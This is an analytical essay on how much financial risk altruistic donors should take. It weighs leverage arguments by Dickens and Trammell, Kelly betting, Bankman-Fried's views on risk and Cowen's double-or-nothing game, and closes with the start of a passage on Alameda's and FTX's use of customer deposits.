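- **Research on existential risks,** meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Dickens uses 1, because the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt had argued that returns to research are roughly logarithmic.

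These estimates are largely inconclusive. For health programmes, made-up but defensible inputs moved the estimate from 24 to 1. At the same premium and volatility, that raises the implied shareholding from 8% of one's wealth to 195%. Dickens thought 24 was implausible, but his figures do not show that altruists as a group belong well below 1, where the case for heavy borrowing is strongest.

He had two further arguments for leverage. First, if most altruists invest too cautiously, a few can offset this by taking more risk. Second, a growing movement can expect future donations, which, like a young worker's future wages, are a large and fairly safe asset. If a cause's only current funder has $10 million and expects others to give later gifts with a present value of $20 million, she could treat those gifts as cash and take three times as much risk with her $10 million.

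Dickens also urged donors to look for investments that do not move with other donors' holdings. In an example from his follow-up, *Uncorrelated Investments for Altruists*, a small donor moves $1 million out of shares and bonds and into an uncorrelated asset. Even if the asset's expected return is only 1%, the move is as good as a guaranteed $7,000 a year, or 0.7%. With an expected return of 3%, the benefit rises to 5.9% a year. In another follow-up, *Asset allocation and leverage for altruists with constraints*, he concludes that if other altruists already hold the assets with the highest expected returns and use enough leverage, a small donor should buy something different and bet against those assets.

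### The returns Dickens expected

Dickens also hoped to beat the market. He expected a fund that buys cheap shares and recent winners to earn about 9% a year after inflation, with a volatility of 13%. At a relative risk aversion of 1, the fund's ideal leverage was 6.1 to 1. Combining this fund with one that follows price trends raised the ideal to 7.8 to 1, compared with 3.4 to 1 for an ordinary diversified portfolio.

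Carl Shulman objected to these forecasts in the comments. He argued that if anyone who read the research could make such large gains, very rich investors would pile in until the gains disappeared. He accepted the basic idea, and agreed that effective altruists as a group should use more leverage and pay attention to how their investments move together. But he worried that readers would lose their savings without understanding what they were doing, and that effective altruism would get the blame.

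Another commenter called the projected returns "insane" and said that anyone using 8 to 1 leverage would go broke. Dickens replied that he had not recommended 8 to 1, which came from a calculation with many limitations, and that most of his essay would survive if nobody could beat the market. He was right on the last point, since 3.4 to 1 is still a lot of leverage.

The fund's record supports the critics. When the second commenter wrote, it had fallen by 20% over three years, whereas Dickens's figures implied a gain of about 27%. At leverage of 6.1 to 1, a 16% fall would wipe an investor out. The same commenter later reported that the fund had since gained 7% a year, while a global share fund had gained 13.5%. Dickens then conceded that he had relied on too short a history and underestimated volatility. He still defended the strategy, because cheap shares had done badly mainly by becoming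 even cheaper compared with expensive ones, while the companies themselves had done reasonably well. That may be a reason to expect a recovery, but an investor whose broker had already sold everything would not have benefited from it.

### Trammell's case for caution

The economist Philip Trammell once argued that philanthropists should take a lot of financial risk, but he changed his mind in *Against much financial risk tolerance*, written after FTX collapsed. He accepts that a donor should maximise the expected good done, so his argument does not rely on special caution about saving lives. He argues that maximising expected good does not require an unusually risky portfolio.

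He begins with a billionaire who is saving for himself and wants 60% of his money in shares and 40% in bonds. The billionaire divides his $1 billion among 1,000 managers, and 999 of them follow this plan. It would be silly for the last manager to put her $1 million, 0.1% of the fortune, entirely into shares on the grounds that her results hardly matter. Donors to a shared cause are in the same position. If the others have the right mixture, a small donor should copy it.

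The right mixture for the whole group depends on its relative risk aversion. In 2021 two staff members at Open Philanthropy estimated this at 0.375 for global health, which in the formula gives 5.2 times wealth. Trammell thinks their figure measures how quickly the benefit of each extra dollar would fall if donors spent more and nothing else changed. But when markets boom, governments and other donors also have more to spend on malaria. Wages in Nairobi may rise too, which raises the price of crops from rural Kenya and leaves farming families there better fed and less likely to die of the disease. In a slump these effects reverse, and a donated dollar does more good. So the true figure is probably higher than 0.375, though nobody has measured by how much.

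Trammell also rejects several reasons for setting the number at 1. The Kelly stake, which corresponds to 1, gives the highest long-run growth, but growth is not the donor's goal. Cotton-Barratt's argument about research assumes something very close to its conclusion. Christiano had also argued for a figure of about 1, on the grounds that a patient investor's influence depends on his or her share of the world's wealth. Trammell replies that influence need not rise in proportion to that share. People with different goals can bargain, and they will make the best deals first, so a second 1% of the world's wealth may buy less influence than the first.

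Trammell shows that relative risk aversion can change as a cause grows, using the example of protecting humanity from extinction. If every $100 million spent halves the remaining risk, relative risk aversion is about 0.7 when the cause has $100 million and 3.5 when it has $500 million. The same donor should borrow to invest in the first case and hold plenty of bonds in the second.

Trammell thinks donors should, by default, invest about as cautiously as households do. He reasons that if a donor simply wants to support a poor family, the money should carry about as much risk as the family would choose. He admits this is weak evidence, but considers it a better starting point than a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.

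Households, however, seem much more risk-averse when they invest than when they save. If shares have a premium of 5% and a volatility of 14%, someone who holds 60% shares is acting as if their relative risk aversion were 4.25. The same people's saving habits suggest a number only moderately above 1. Trammell thinks it more likely that Merton's formula leaves out things people sensibly care about than that most people invest too timidly and donors should not copy them. Share prices crash more often than Merton assumed. Sudden spending cuts are also painful in themselves, including for charities, which may have to dismiss staff and move offices when they lose funding.

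He also argues that the comparison with a young worker can support caution. Future donations are less steady than wages, because causes go in and out of fashion and much of effective altruism's new money comes from founders of technology companies. If those donations behave more like shares than bonds, the movement already owns a large, risky asset that it cannot sell, so it should keep its current savings safe. I find this convincing for a movement with a few very rich backers, but less so for a cause with many small donors on regular salaries.

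### Why some donors should found startups and others should hold bonds

Trammell does recommend some large risks. Founders usually keep most of their own company, because buyers worry that a founder who wants to sell may know of a hidden problem or stop working hard. On average, founders must earn extra to make up for the independent risk this leaves them with. A donor who provides only a small part of a cause's funding can earn that extra money without minding the risk much. So altruists should be unusually willing to start companies, as Shulman had argued in 2012.

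But startups carry market risk as well. Suppose that a group of donors would ideally have 60% of its money in shares, and that when shares fall by 10%, startups fall by 20%. If $30 of every $100 is in startups, the group loses $6 in such a fall, the same as it would with $60 in shares. The founders' startups then carry all the market risk the group wants, so everyone else should hold only bonds. The extra pay for founders makes it worth having somewhat more than $30 in startups, but it gives the other donors no reason to buy shares.

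The danger was evident in 2022, when cryptocurrencies crashed, Meta and Asana lost most of their value, share prices fell in general, and FTX collapsed. FTX's deposits were missing because of fraud, but the other losses came from market risk that much of the movement's money shared. A donor with safe assets would have had money to give when charities needed it most.

One of Trammell's arguments favours more risk. A donor willing to fund any cause can move on to the next-best one as the first fills up, so the donor's returns to giving fall more slowly than those of any single cause. In one simple version of his model, this halves the donor's relative risk aversion. A fall from 3 to 1.5, for example, doubles the ideal holding from 0.65 to 1.3 times the donor's wealth.

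Trammell does not combine all this into a calculation, because he would have to make up too many of the inputs. He guesses that effective altruists should take about as much risk as ordinary charitable foundations do, which is slightly more than individuals take. Foundations tend to have around 70% of their money in public and private companies, 10% in cash and bonds, and 20% in other assets that behave like a mixture of the two.

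### The replies to Trammell

One commenter reviewed Trammell's arguments and concluded that, taken together, they favoured more risk. The commenter argued that a donor can always help one more household, so extra money loses its value more slowly for a donor than for a family. Natural disasters, which cause many of the worst emergencies in poor countries, also have little to do with the stock market, so a donor's best opportunities should depend much less on share prices than a typical investor's own needs do.

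Trammell answered that people with different intuitions could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same considerations. In his view, earlier effective altruist writers had absorbed the arguments for risk much better than the arguments against it. This is fair, but he offers little evidence for his central claim about correlation. He acknowledges in a footnote that two analyses found either no link or a negative one between share prices and economic growth. He then offers to bet that the world economy will be larger after thirty years if shares return 10% a year, and smaller if they lose 10% a year. He would probably win, but those are extreme cases, and most donors need to know what happens in an ordinary recession.

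The commenter also pointed out that "safe bonds" were not safe in 2022, when American government bonds lost about 13%. Trammell's advice for that year works only if the donor held cash or bonds about to mature. A donor with a typical bond fund would also have lost money.

### Margin calls, interest and volatility

Even a donor who chooses a low value for relative risk aversion will find the formula hard to follow in practice. The most obvious problem is the margin call, a broker's demand for more cash. A customer who sells nothing along the way faces these limits at the 25% minimum margin that American brokers must enforce.

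| Shares held per dollar of the donor's own | Fall that triggers a margin call | Fall that wipes out the donor |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 56% | 67% |
| $2 | 33% | 50% |
| $3 | 11% | 33% |

The 2007–2009 market crash would have triggered a margin call in every row of the table. Tomasik notes that Interactive Brokers, the cheap lender that he and Dickens both recommend, can choose which of a customer's shares to sell. Forced sales protect the lender, so nearly all the loss falls on the donor and the charities. Tomasik therefore recommends borrowing well below the limit.

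A donor can avoid margin calls by selling some shares whenever prices fall, as Merton's formula requires anyway, but this loses money when prices fall and then recover. If the market falls by 10% and then rises by 11.1%, it is back where it started. A donor who holds shares worth twice their wealth, and sells enough after the fall to return to that ratio, loses 20% and then gains 22.2%, ending up 2.2% down. These losses add up faster in a more volatile market, and they are why median growth in the first table drops to zero at 3.9 times wealth.

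Dickens defended volatility as a measure of risk in "Upside Volatility Is Bad," a November 2025 post in his newsletter, Philosophical Multicore. Some investors consider it a poor measure, but his view is consistent with the formula for variance, which counts unusually large gains as well as large losses.

Interest can make borrowing pointless. In 2017 Irlam found that most American brokers charged 6–7 percentage points more than the safe rate, more than the entire 5-point premium on shares. Interactive Brokers charged 1 to 1.5 points more. If the loan costs 1 point more than the safe rate, the ideal holding of shares at a relative risk aversion of 1 falls from 1.95 times wealth to 1.56. Irlam saw little appeal in the alternatives to a broker's loan, because funds with built-in leverage lagged by 1.4 to 1.8 points a year and suitable options were too expensive.

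The donor may also be wrong about the inputs. Irlam calculates that even a century of data leaves the average return on shares uncertain by about 3.4 percentage points in either direction. If the true equity premium were 1.6% instead of 5%, someone with a relative risk aversion of 1 should hold 63% of their wealth in shares and borrow nothing.

Taking too much risk is worse than taking too little. In Merton's model, a donor who takes half the ideal amount of risk still gets three quarters of the benefit, while one who takes double the ideal amount gets none. A donor who invests as if relative risk aversion were 2, when it is really 0.5, gives up a little over half of the possible gain. One who assumes 0.5 when it is really 2 ends up far worse off than if they had stayed in cash. Since estimates of risk aversion range from below 0.5 to above 3, this is a strong reason to borrow much less than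 the low estimates imply.

The advocates of leverage were careful with their own money. Dickens wrote that he used something between his proposed strategy and a more traditional portfolio. Irlam had calculated that 300% was ideal, but he kept his charitable savings in an ordinary small-company stock fund and borrowed nothing, because he could not find a way to borrow that he trusted.

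## Bankman-Fried's case for betting nearly everything

Sam Bankman-Fried argued for much larger risks than Tomasik or Dickens had recommended, and he had far more money to risk. He left Jane Street to start a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, and founded the exchange FTX in 2019. By early 2022 he had tens of billions of dollars, at least on paper, and said he would give almost all of it away.

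Bankman-Fried explained his attitude to risk in a Twitter thread in December 2020 and in two podcast interviews released in 2022. He discussed bets with a donor's own money or, in one thought experiment, with the whole world. Someone could agree with all his arguments and still think it wrong to use customers' deposits, so the arguments deserve their own assessment.

### The Kelly stake

The thread is about how much to bet when the odds are in one's favour. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed betting the share of one's wealth that gives the highest long-run growth rate, which is known as the Kelly stake.

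Suppose a bet pays b dollars for every dollar staked with probability p, and otherwise loses the stake. A bettor who stakes a share f of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + bf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Over many rounds, wins will make up a share of about p, so wealth grows in each round by an average of

growth = p × ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

The logarithms appear because wealth multiplies from one round to the next, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A slightly larger stake raises the first term and lowers the second. Growth is highest where the two changes cancel out:

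pb ÷ (1 + bf) = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f = p − (1 − p) ÷ b

With a 75% chance of winning at even money, the Kelly stake is 0.75 − 0.25, or half of one's wealth. With a 51% chance, it is only 2%. Staking 4% on the 51% bet would reduce growth to about zero, and staking more would make the bettor poorer over time. *Optimal Betting* (2025) describes even the correct Kelly stake as "rather aggressive" because wealth swings widely.

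Hsieh (2017) points out in *On Kelly Betting* that people who want the highest expected wealth should stake everything on an even-money bet, however small their advantage. With a 51% chance of winning, each dollar staked returns $1.02 on average, so a bigger stake always raises expected wealth. Staking everything also carries a 49% chance of going broke in the first round.

### The December 2020 thread

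Sarah Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes the thread at length. Bankman-Fried imagined having $100,000 and being offered a one-time bet with a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake is 0.1 − 0.9 ÷ 10,000 = 0.09991 of the total, or about $10,000. He thought that was reasonable in many cases, but said he would probably bet about $50,000.

| Stake | After a loss (90%) | After a win (10%) | Average result | Growth per round if repeated, in logs |
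|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $90,000 | about $100 million | about $10 million | 0.60 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | about $500 million | about $50 million | 0.23 |
| $100,000 | $0 | about $1 billion | about $100 million | none, as the first loss ends the game |

The last column matters only if the bettor can play again. Someone who stakes a tenth of their wealth in each of ten rounds and wins once ends up with about $39 million, compared with just under $1 million for someone who stakes half each time and also wins once. But Bankman-Fried specified a single bet, for which the growth rate is a poor guide, and his larger stake gives an average result five times that of the smaller one.

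Bankman-Fried wanted the higher average because he would be donating the money. He wrote that the Kelly stake is based on the assumption that the value of money follows its logarithm, whereas for him it was "closer to linear". Malaria killed about 400,000 people a year, and at about $5,000 to save a life, a donor could spend $2 billion a year on that disease alone. Adding other diseases, climate change, animal welfare and the risks from new technology brought the total into the trillions. He therefore argued that a donor should have essentially no risk aversion about thousands or millions of dollars. He held back half of the $100,000 only because a person who loses everything can never bet again.

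His stake was much smaller than his argument supports. By the author's calculation, betting $50,000 implies a relative risk aversion of about 0.76, closer to the Kelly bettor's 1 than to the 0 of someone who values every dollar equally. Even at 0.5, the right stake would be about $99,000.

The argument is mostly sound for someone with $100,000, because even a $1 billion win would be small next to what governments and donors spend on the world's problems. It is weaker for a billionaire. Bankman-Fried compared his money with the cost of solving those problems, but how fast returns fall depends on how much money is already going to the projects he would fund. A problem that would cost trillions to solve may be receiving only a few billion dollars. Another billion would then make a big difference, and the billion after that would make a smaller one.

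Suppose a donor has $10 billion, can bet it all at double or nothing, and gives to a cause with logarithmic returns. By the author's calculation, the donor should accept the bet if the chance of winning is above 50.2% when others are providing $1 trillion, 52% when they are providing $100 billion, and 63% when they are providing $10 billion.

### Whether the Kelly stake needs logarithmic utility

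Constantin thinks Bankman-Fried misunderstood where the Kelly stake comes from. The logarithm in Kelly's argument comes from repeatedly betting a share of one's wealth, not from an assumption that money has logarithmic value. Constantin therefore thinks Kelly's advice applies to almost anyone who cares about long-run wealth.

A writer who posts as SimonM defends a similar position in *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*. In one example, a share is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 40% in each period. It gains 5% on average, but one good period and one bad one turn $100 into $90. An investor who keeps all their wealth in the share will almost certainly lose money over time. One who keeps a quarter of their wealth in it, and rebalances every period, gains about 1.25% over one good period and one bad one.

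A theorem also supports Kelly betting. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) shows that if two people face the same favourable bets indefinitely and only one uses Kelly stakes, that person's wealth will, with probability 1, eventually exceed any given multiple of the other's. The proof assumes nothing about how either person values money.

Abram Demski replies in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* that a person who cares about average wealth has no reason to be persuaded. If the bets are independent, the average result of two rounds is the average of the first multiplied by the average of the second. Maximising each average maximises the product, so a person who would stake everything once should stake everything every time.

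Demski illustrates the disagreement with a bet on a fair coin that triples the stake on heads and loses it on tails. A player starts with $100 and bets half of their money on each of 100 flips, so each head doubles their money and each tail halves it. With exactly 50 heads, the player ends with $100. With 51 heads they end with $400, and with 49 they end with $25. Those last two results are equally likely and average $212.50. A Kelly bettor plans for the typical sequence of flips, while someone who cares about the average gives great weight to the lucky sequences.

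Betting everything has a high average return because a perfect winning streak has a small positive probability after any number of rounds, and the prize is large enough to make up for the low probability. Constantin attributes the high average to scenarios with zero probability, but a reader pointed out in the comments that such scenarios add nothing to an average. After 20 rounds with a 51% chance of winning each, someone who bets everything has a 1 in 706,000 chance of having multiplied their money by about a million. Their average result is 1.49 times their starting money, compared with 1.01 for the Kelly bettor. In almost every case, though, the Kelly bettor still has money and the other player has none.

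Economists had this argument decades earlier. According to *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives*, Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton showed that betting for maximum growth maximises expected utility only if utility is logarithmic. Samuelson did not dispute Kelly's mathematics, according to *A resource theory of gambling* (2025), but objected to the claim that every investor should follow it.

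Samuelson's position supports Bankman-Fried's narrow point that a donor has no reason to stop at the Kelly stake if each extra dollar does the same amount of good. But Constantin is right that such a donor must accept near-certain ruin if the bets continue long enough. Demski still considers Kelly a decent rule of thumb, mainly because the value of money seems to be roughly logarithmic for most people. For a donor, the remaining question is how quickly the returns to giving fall.

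### The 80,000 Hours interview

80,000 Hours released an interview with Bankman-Fried in April 2022. (It has since added a notice that it no longer endorses the episode's portrayal of him as a positive example.) The host, Rob Wiblin, asked him why he had taken such a high-risk approach to doing good.

Bankman-Fried answered that good itself has no diminishing returns, because "more good is more good." He accepted that money might have them, but thought the world was big enough that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good things to do with it. Reducing the effects of a single tropical disease, for example, could cost $1 billion a year. He concluded that donors should be "pretty aggressive".

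Wiblin agreed, and said that a donor does not really face declining returns on the scale of one person's fortune. He said that betting $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be "madness" for someone who wanted to spend the money, but "not so crazy" for an altruist. He added that it might be only an even bet, but that altruists should be much more open to gambles like it. Bankman-Fried said he completely agreed.

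The $100 billion figure does not support this, because it is a guess about when a donor would run out of good projects, and returns can start falling long before then. A fair double-or-nothing bet leaves average wealth unchanged, so someone who values every dollar equally should be indifferent to it. A donor with $10 billion should refuse the bet if a second $10 billion would do any less good than the first.

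Constantin gives a reason to expect each extra dollar to do less good as the total grows. Doubling a donation to a few thousand dollars can double the number of bednets it buys, but few organisations could absorb a billion dollars by doing more of the same thing. Bankman-Fried's own fund gave to many small, new organisations, and a donor choosing among such a mixture will normally fund the best ones first. Constantin quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's joke that the first dollar pays for a lobbying group run by superstars, and the ten-billionth for a tramp with a misspelt "lobbyist" scrawled on his shirt.

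Bankman-Fried's main example of risk-taking in the interview was starting FTX. He thought it had at most a 20% chance of success, but the largest exchanges were making a few billion dollars a year. A fifth of that would be perhaps $400 million a year, which he reduced to about $100 million because FTX might succeed without becoming the largest. Constantin objects that a selfish and fairly cautious person would take this bet too. Alameda was already making money, and if the exchange had failed as a business, its founder would have lost mainly time and the cost of building it, far less than someone who loses a $10 billion bet on a coin flip.

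Wiblin also asked Bankman-Fried how much he was likely to give away in the end. Bankman-Fried put the chance of giving less than $1 billion at less than 10%, and the chance of giving more than $50 billion at about half. FTX went bankrupt seven months after the interview came out.

### A certain $1 billion or a 10% chance of $15 billion

Wiblin wrote in his introduction to the episode that a person offered either $1 million to keep or a 10% chance of $15 million should play it safe. But he said someone choosing between donating $1 billion for certain and a 10% chance of donating $15 billion should take the option with the higher expected value, "and so swing for the fences". He called this approach "totally rational".

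The journalist Matt Yglesias criticised the passage after FTX collapsed, in Slow Boring's *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*. He had no objection to the reasoning at a smaller scale. If 100 global health donors each took a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million, they would raise about $150 million instead of $100 million. With billions, however, he thought that returns clearly diminish in grant-making, political advocacy and movement-building. He also thought instability was harmful, because people do not want to join projects that might suddenly vanish, and abrupt closures waste what people have built.

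Yglesias imagined a "Probability Fairy" who offers a donor a 50.00001% chance of doubling their money, with the donor losing everything otherwise. For someone with $10 billion, the expected gain is only $2,000. Losing would close every project the donor supports, which would cost far more than $2,000, so the donor should refuse even if every dollar does the same amount of good.

A Slow Boring reader defended Wiblin, pointing out that Wiblin's introduction defined expected value as probability multiplied by the goodness of the outcome, which allows for diminishing returns. The reader added that someone who is still choosing a career and has not yet made any money has no grantees to let down.

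The reader is right about the definition, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because a donor can be risk-neutral about good done and still be cautious with money. Suppose a donor's first $1 billion would save 200,000 lives and the second would save another 100,000. A fair double-or-nothing bet on the first billion would give an even chance of saving 300,000 lives or none, for an average of 150,000. A donor who cares only about the expected number of lives saved should refuse the bet and save 200,000 for certain, because the second billion would save fewer lives than the first.

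Wiblin published a correction a few weeks after FTX collapsed. He agreed with Yglesias that returns diminish at large scales, and faster in small fields such as those Bankman-Fried cared about most. He wrote that calling the approach totally rational had been "somewhere between an oversimplification and an error". He now leaned towards the certain $1 billion, but would still choose a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million, because $15 million would add less than 1% to the fields he wanted to fund. He also regretted not asking Bankman-Fried about bets that could do more harm than good. A donor who gambles with a whole endowment can leave people who planned their careers around it without funding, and other donors may have lost money at the same time.

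One commenter asked how Wiblin could have recommended something he now called "severely misguided". Wiblin replied that he had always believed in diminishing returns. He said he had used "totally rational" to mean thinking in terms of expected value, and that nobody else at 80,000 Hours normally checked the substance of episode introductions. His reply fairly describes the written introduction, which did refer to goodness, but it is less consistent with his spoken remark that altruists do not really face declining returns on the scale of one person's fortune.

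Another commenter still preferred the gamble. The certain $1 billion is better only if the average dollar of the $15 billion does less than two thirds as much good as a dollar of the first billion. If effectiveness fell steadily, this would require the last dollar to do less than about a third as much good as the first. The commenter doubted that effectiveness would fall so far, since a donor with that much money could try new and much larger projects.

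Neither Yglesias nor Wiblin worked out how much money a field must already have for the gamble to be better than the certain sum, so the following calculation is this report's own. It assumes logarithmic returns and a field that already has M billion dollars. The certain $1 billion is worth ln(M + 1), and the 10% chance of $15 billion is worth an average of 0.1 × ln(M + 15) + 0.9 × ln(M).

| Money the field already has | Certain sum that would be as good as the gamble | Better choice |
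|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.32 billion | certain $1 billion |
| $5 billion | $0.74 billion | certain $1 billion |
| $11.5 billion | $1.00 billion | about equal |
| $20 billion | $1.15 billion | gamble |
| $100 billion | $1.41 billion | gamble |

Wiblin thought that $15 billion would multiply the resources of the relevant fields by between two and five, which implies that they already had between $3.75 billion and $15 billion. The gamble is worth about $0.65 billion at the bottom of that range and $1.08 billion at the top. His view that one could make a theoretical case for either option was therefore reasonable. Leaning towards the certain sum was reasonable too, because the gamble falls short of it by much more at the bottom of the range than it exceeds it at the top. The table also leaves out any harm from the 90% chance of getting nothing, which would be small for someone with no grantees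 but could be decisive for an established foundation.

### Cowen's game

In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried confirmed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, and that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen then described a more extreme bet, with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

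Bankman-Fried wanted to know that the two Earths would never interact, because people from one might otherwise have settled the other eventually, and the copy would then add less. He also wondered how anyone could be sure that the offer was real. With those doubts set aside, he was willing to play. Cowen asked whether repeated play would not simply lead to "nonexistence". Not necessarily, Bankman-Fried said, since it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead. (Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, later testified that he had talked about accepting a similar coin flip.)

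| Rounds played | Chance that anything survives | Number of worlds if it does | Expected number of worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 1 in 418 trillion | about 1.1 quadrillion | 2.69 |

Each extra round raises the expected number of worlds by 2%, so someone who maximises that number always has a reason to play again, and no stopping point is best. But a player who never stops will destroy everything with probability 1. Bankman-Fried's hopeful answer works for any fixed number of rounds, but not for playing forever.

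Diminishing returns to money do not help here, because the prizes are whole worlds. Cowen was referring to the St Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713. A player wins $2 if a fair coin lands tails on the first flip, $4 if the first tails comes on the second flip, $8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli suggested that the value of money grows with the logarithm of the amount, which makes the game worth the same as a guaranteed $4. But as *Daniel Bernoulli’s Utility* explains, the mathematician Karl Menger saw in the 1930s that this does not solve the problem, because the expected total is infinite again if the prizes are units of value instead of dollars.

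Bankman-Fried acknowledged to Cowen that the mathematics of expected value works well only with finite numbers. But Cowen's game is troubling even with finite numbers, because the chance that anyone survives ten rounds is only about 1 in 840.

One way to refuse is to deny that two Earths are twice as good as one, even if they never interact. That justifies rejecting this particular offer, but Cowen could increase the prize. Another way, which Constantin suggests, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. This would eventually stop the game, but very late. A player who ignores only chances below one in a million could still agree in advance to 20 rounds, with a 1 in 706,000 chance of survival.

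The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any rule for handling tiny probabilities has a serious drawback. (Beckstead also ran Bankman-Fried's foundation.) They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by another 0.1%, and each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night.

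Beckstead and Thomas describe someone who makes every swap as reckless. Someone who stops at some point is timid, and must turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. That means giving up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options hard to accept.

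Their argument gives Bankman-Fried's case some support, because it shows that people who reject recklessness have a problem too. But it does not oblige anyone to play Cowen's game, because a person can accept many of the devil's swaps and still refuse Cowen's first round. Each swap offers ten times as much for a 0.1% reduction in the chance of success, whereas Cowen offers only twice as much for a 49% chance of losing everything.

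### Risk aversion about good done

Philosophers have also questioned whether people should be risk-neutral about the good they do. Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average. Pettigrew thinks she can reasonably choose the first, even though new species have no diminishing returns for her.

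Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this choice. In ordinary expected value, a 50% chance of improving on the worst result counts for half of that improvement. Buchak's theory keeps the worst result at full value but lets a cautious person give possible improvements less weight, according to their attitude to risk. If Sheila squares the probability of each improvement, her 50% chance of seeing 100 species counts for 25, well below the 49 she could see for certain.

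Under the same squared weighting, a 10% chance of $15 billion is worth $150 million, even if every dollar does equal good. One round of Cowen's game is worth 0.52 worlds, which is less than the one world we already have. Even someone who is almost risk-neutral, raising probabilities to the power of only 1.03, would refuse to play.

A donor who is cautious about how much good they do may still prefer an option that looks risky. As Pettigrew explains, Buchak argues that a cautious donor should prefer reducing the risk of extinction to improving people's health today, but should prefer improving health to raising the chance of a wonderful long-term future. A small chance of averting a disaster is like insurance, while a small chance of creating a paradise is like a lottery ticket. So a donor could accept Buchak's theory and fund projects against pandemics that are unlikely to succeed, while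 refusing to gamble the money that pays for them.

Buchak's theory recommends refusing Cowen's game, but with other assumptions it can recommend ending the world deliberately. Pettigrew considers giving money to secure a long, happy future for humanity, which would also slightly raise the chance of a long future in which most people suffer terribly. On his illustrative figures, even a mildly risk-averse person who judges by total happiness should instead fund a peaceful end to humanity, because that avoids the worst outcome. Many readers will conclude that something has gone wrong in the argument. Pettigrew remains agnostic about what in a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*

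James Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that people may be cautious about their own welfare, but should maximise expected welfare when their choices affect others, as donors' choices do. For example, suppose 1,000 people have a fatal disease, and a donor can either cure 100 of them, chosen at random, or take an 11% chance of curing everyone. Each patient has a 10% chance of survival under the first option and an 11% chance under the second, so a donor who chose the first out of caution would lower every patient's chance of survival.

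This is a good argument for taking some risks on other people's behalf, but it does not support playing Cowen's game. Everyone alive today would face a 49% chance of death and get nothing in return, because the second Earth would be full of other people. To justify the bet, a player must believe that creating new lives can make up for ending existing ones. Many people who are happy to maximise the number of lives saved would not accept that.

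Buchak also thinks that when we choose for others, we should take the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless we know that the person affected has a different one. Andreas Mogensen explains that she applies this especially to decisions that mainly affect future people, such as those about climate change. Pettigrew considers her rule too strict, since a one in a million chance that someone would object should not determine the choice. He would give extra weight to the more cautious people without letting them decide everything.

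Pettigrew illustrates this with eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. If the leader falls, she will pull everyone down with her and badly injure them. She knows that five would take the risk to reach the summit and three would rather turn back, but she has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

He applies the principle only where someone might come to harm. A cautious companion has no serious complaint if a traveller picks a holiday destination that could be good or wonderful over one that is sure to be very good. By that standard, a donor can gamble quite freely with a fortune that nobody is relying on yet. Once charities have hired staff and started projects because they were promised grants, the donor's position is closer to the lead climber's.

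## Alameda and FTX, where the money at risk was other people's

In his 2020 thread and in Cowen's game, Bankman-Fried discussed bets with a donor's own money or with imaginary worlds. His companies made many of their real bets with the deposits of FTX's customers, who had not agreed to this. Parker (2026) explains how this happened in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, the opinion Parker wrote for the federal appeals court that upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction. As appeal judges do after a guilty verdict, Parker read the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution.

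### From arbitrage to borrowed money

In 2017 Bankman-Fried left Jane Street, where he had been donating from his salary, to found Alameda. He was mostly risking his own time and future pay, as Carl Shulman had suggested an altruist might. He built the firm around arbitrage, according to YesPress' *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026). Bitcoin cost more in Japan and South Korea than in the United States, so a trader could buy it in the United States and sell it in either country for a profit. The South Korean trade failed, but the Japanese one made tens of millions of dollars.

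An arbitrage trader does not need to predict whether Bitcoin will rise or fall. The main danger is that money gets lost or stuck in transit. Each trade earns only a small percentage, so large profits require a lot of capital, and Alameda borrowed it. Some early loans came from wealthy effective altruists. In 2018 the firm offered lenders a fixed 15% a year and promised "no risk" in its pitch, when safe American government debt paid about 2%. The extra 13 percentage points make sense only as compensation for a risk that the firm denied.

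At a fixed interest rate, lenders also bear most of a large loss but get nothing extra from a large gain. Suppose a trader puts in $10, borrows $90 at 15% and invests the whole $100 for a year. If the investment grows to $150, the trader repays $103.50 and keeps $46.50. If it shrinks to $60, the trader loses $10 and the lenders lose $30. But the lenders have agreed to lend, and they can ask to see accounts, demand collateral or call in the loan.

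In 2018 Alameda's co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and several colleagues left after disputes over risk management and business ethics. Bankman-Fried had registered the company in his own name and kept control of it. The people who left included many of those most likely to object to his later decisions.

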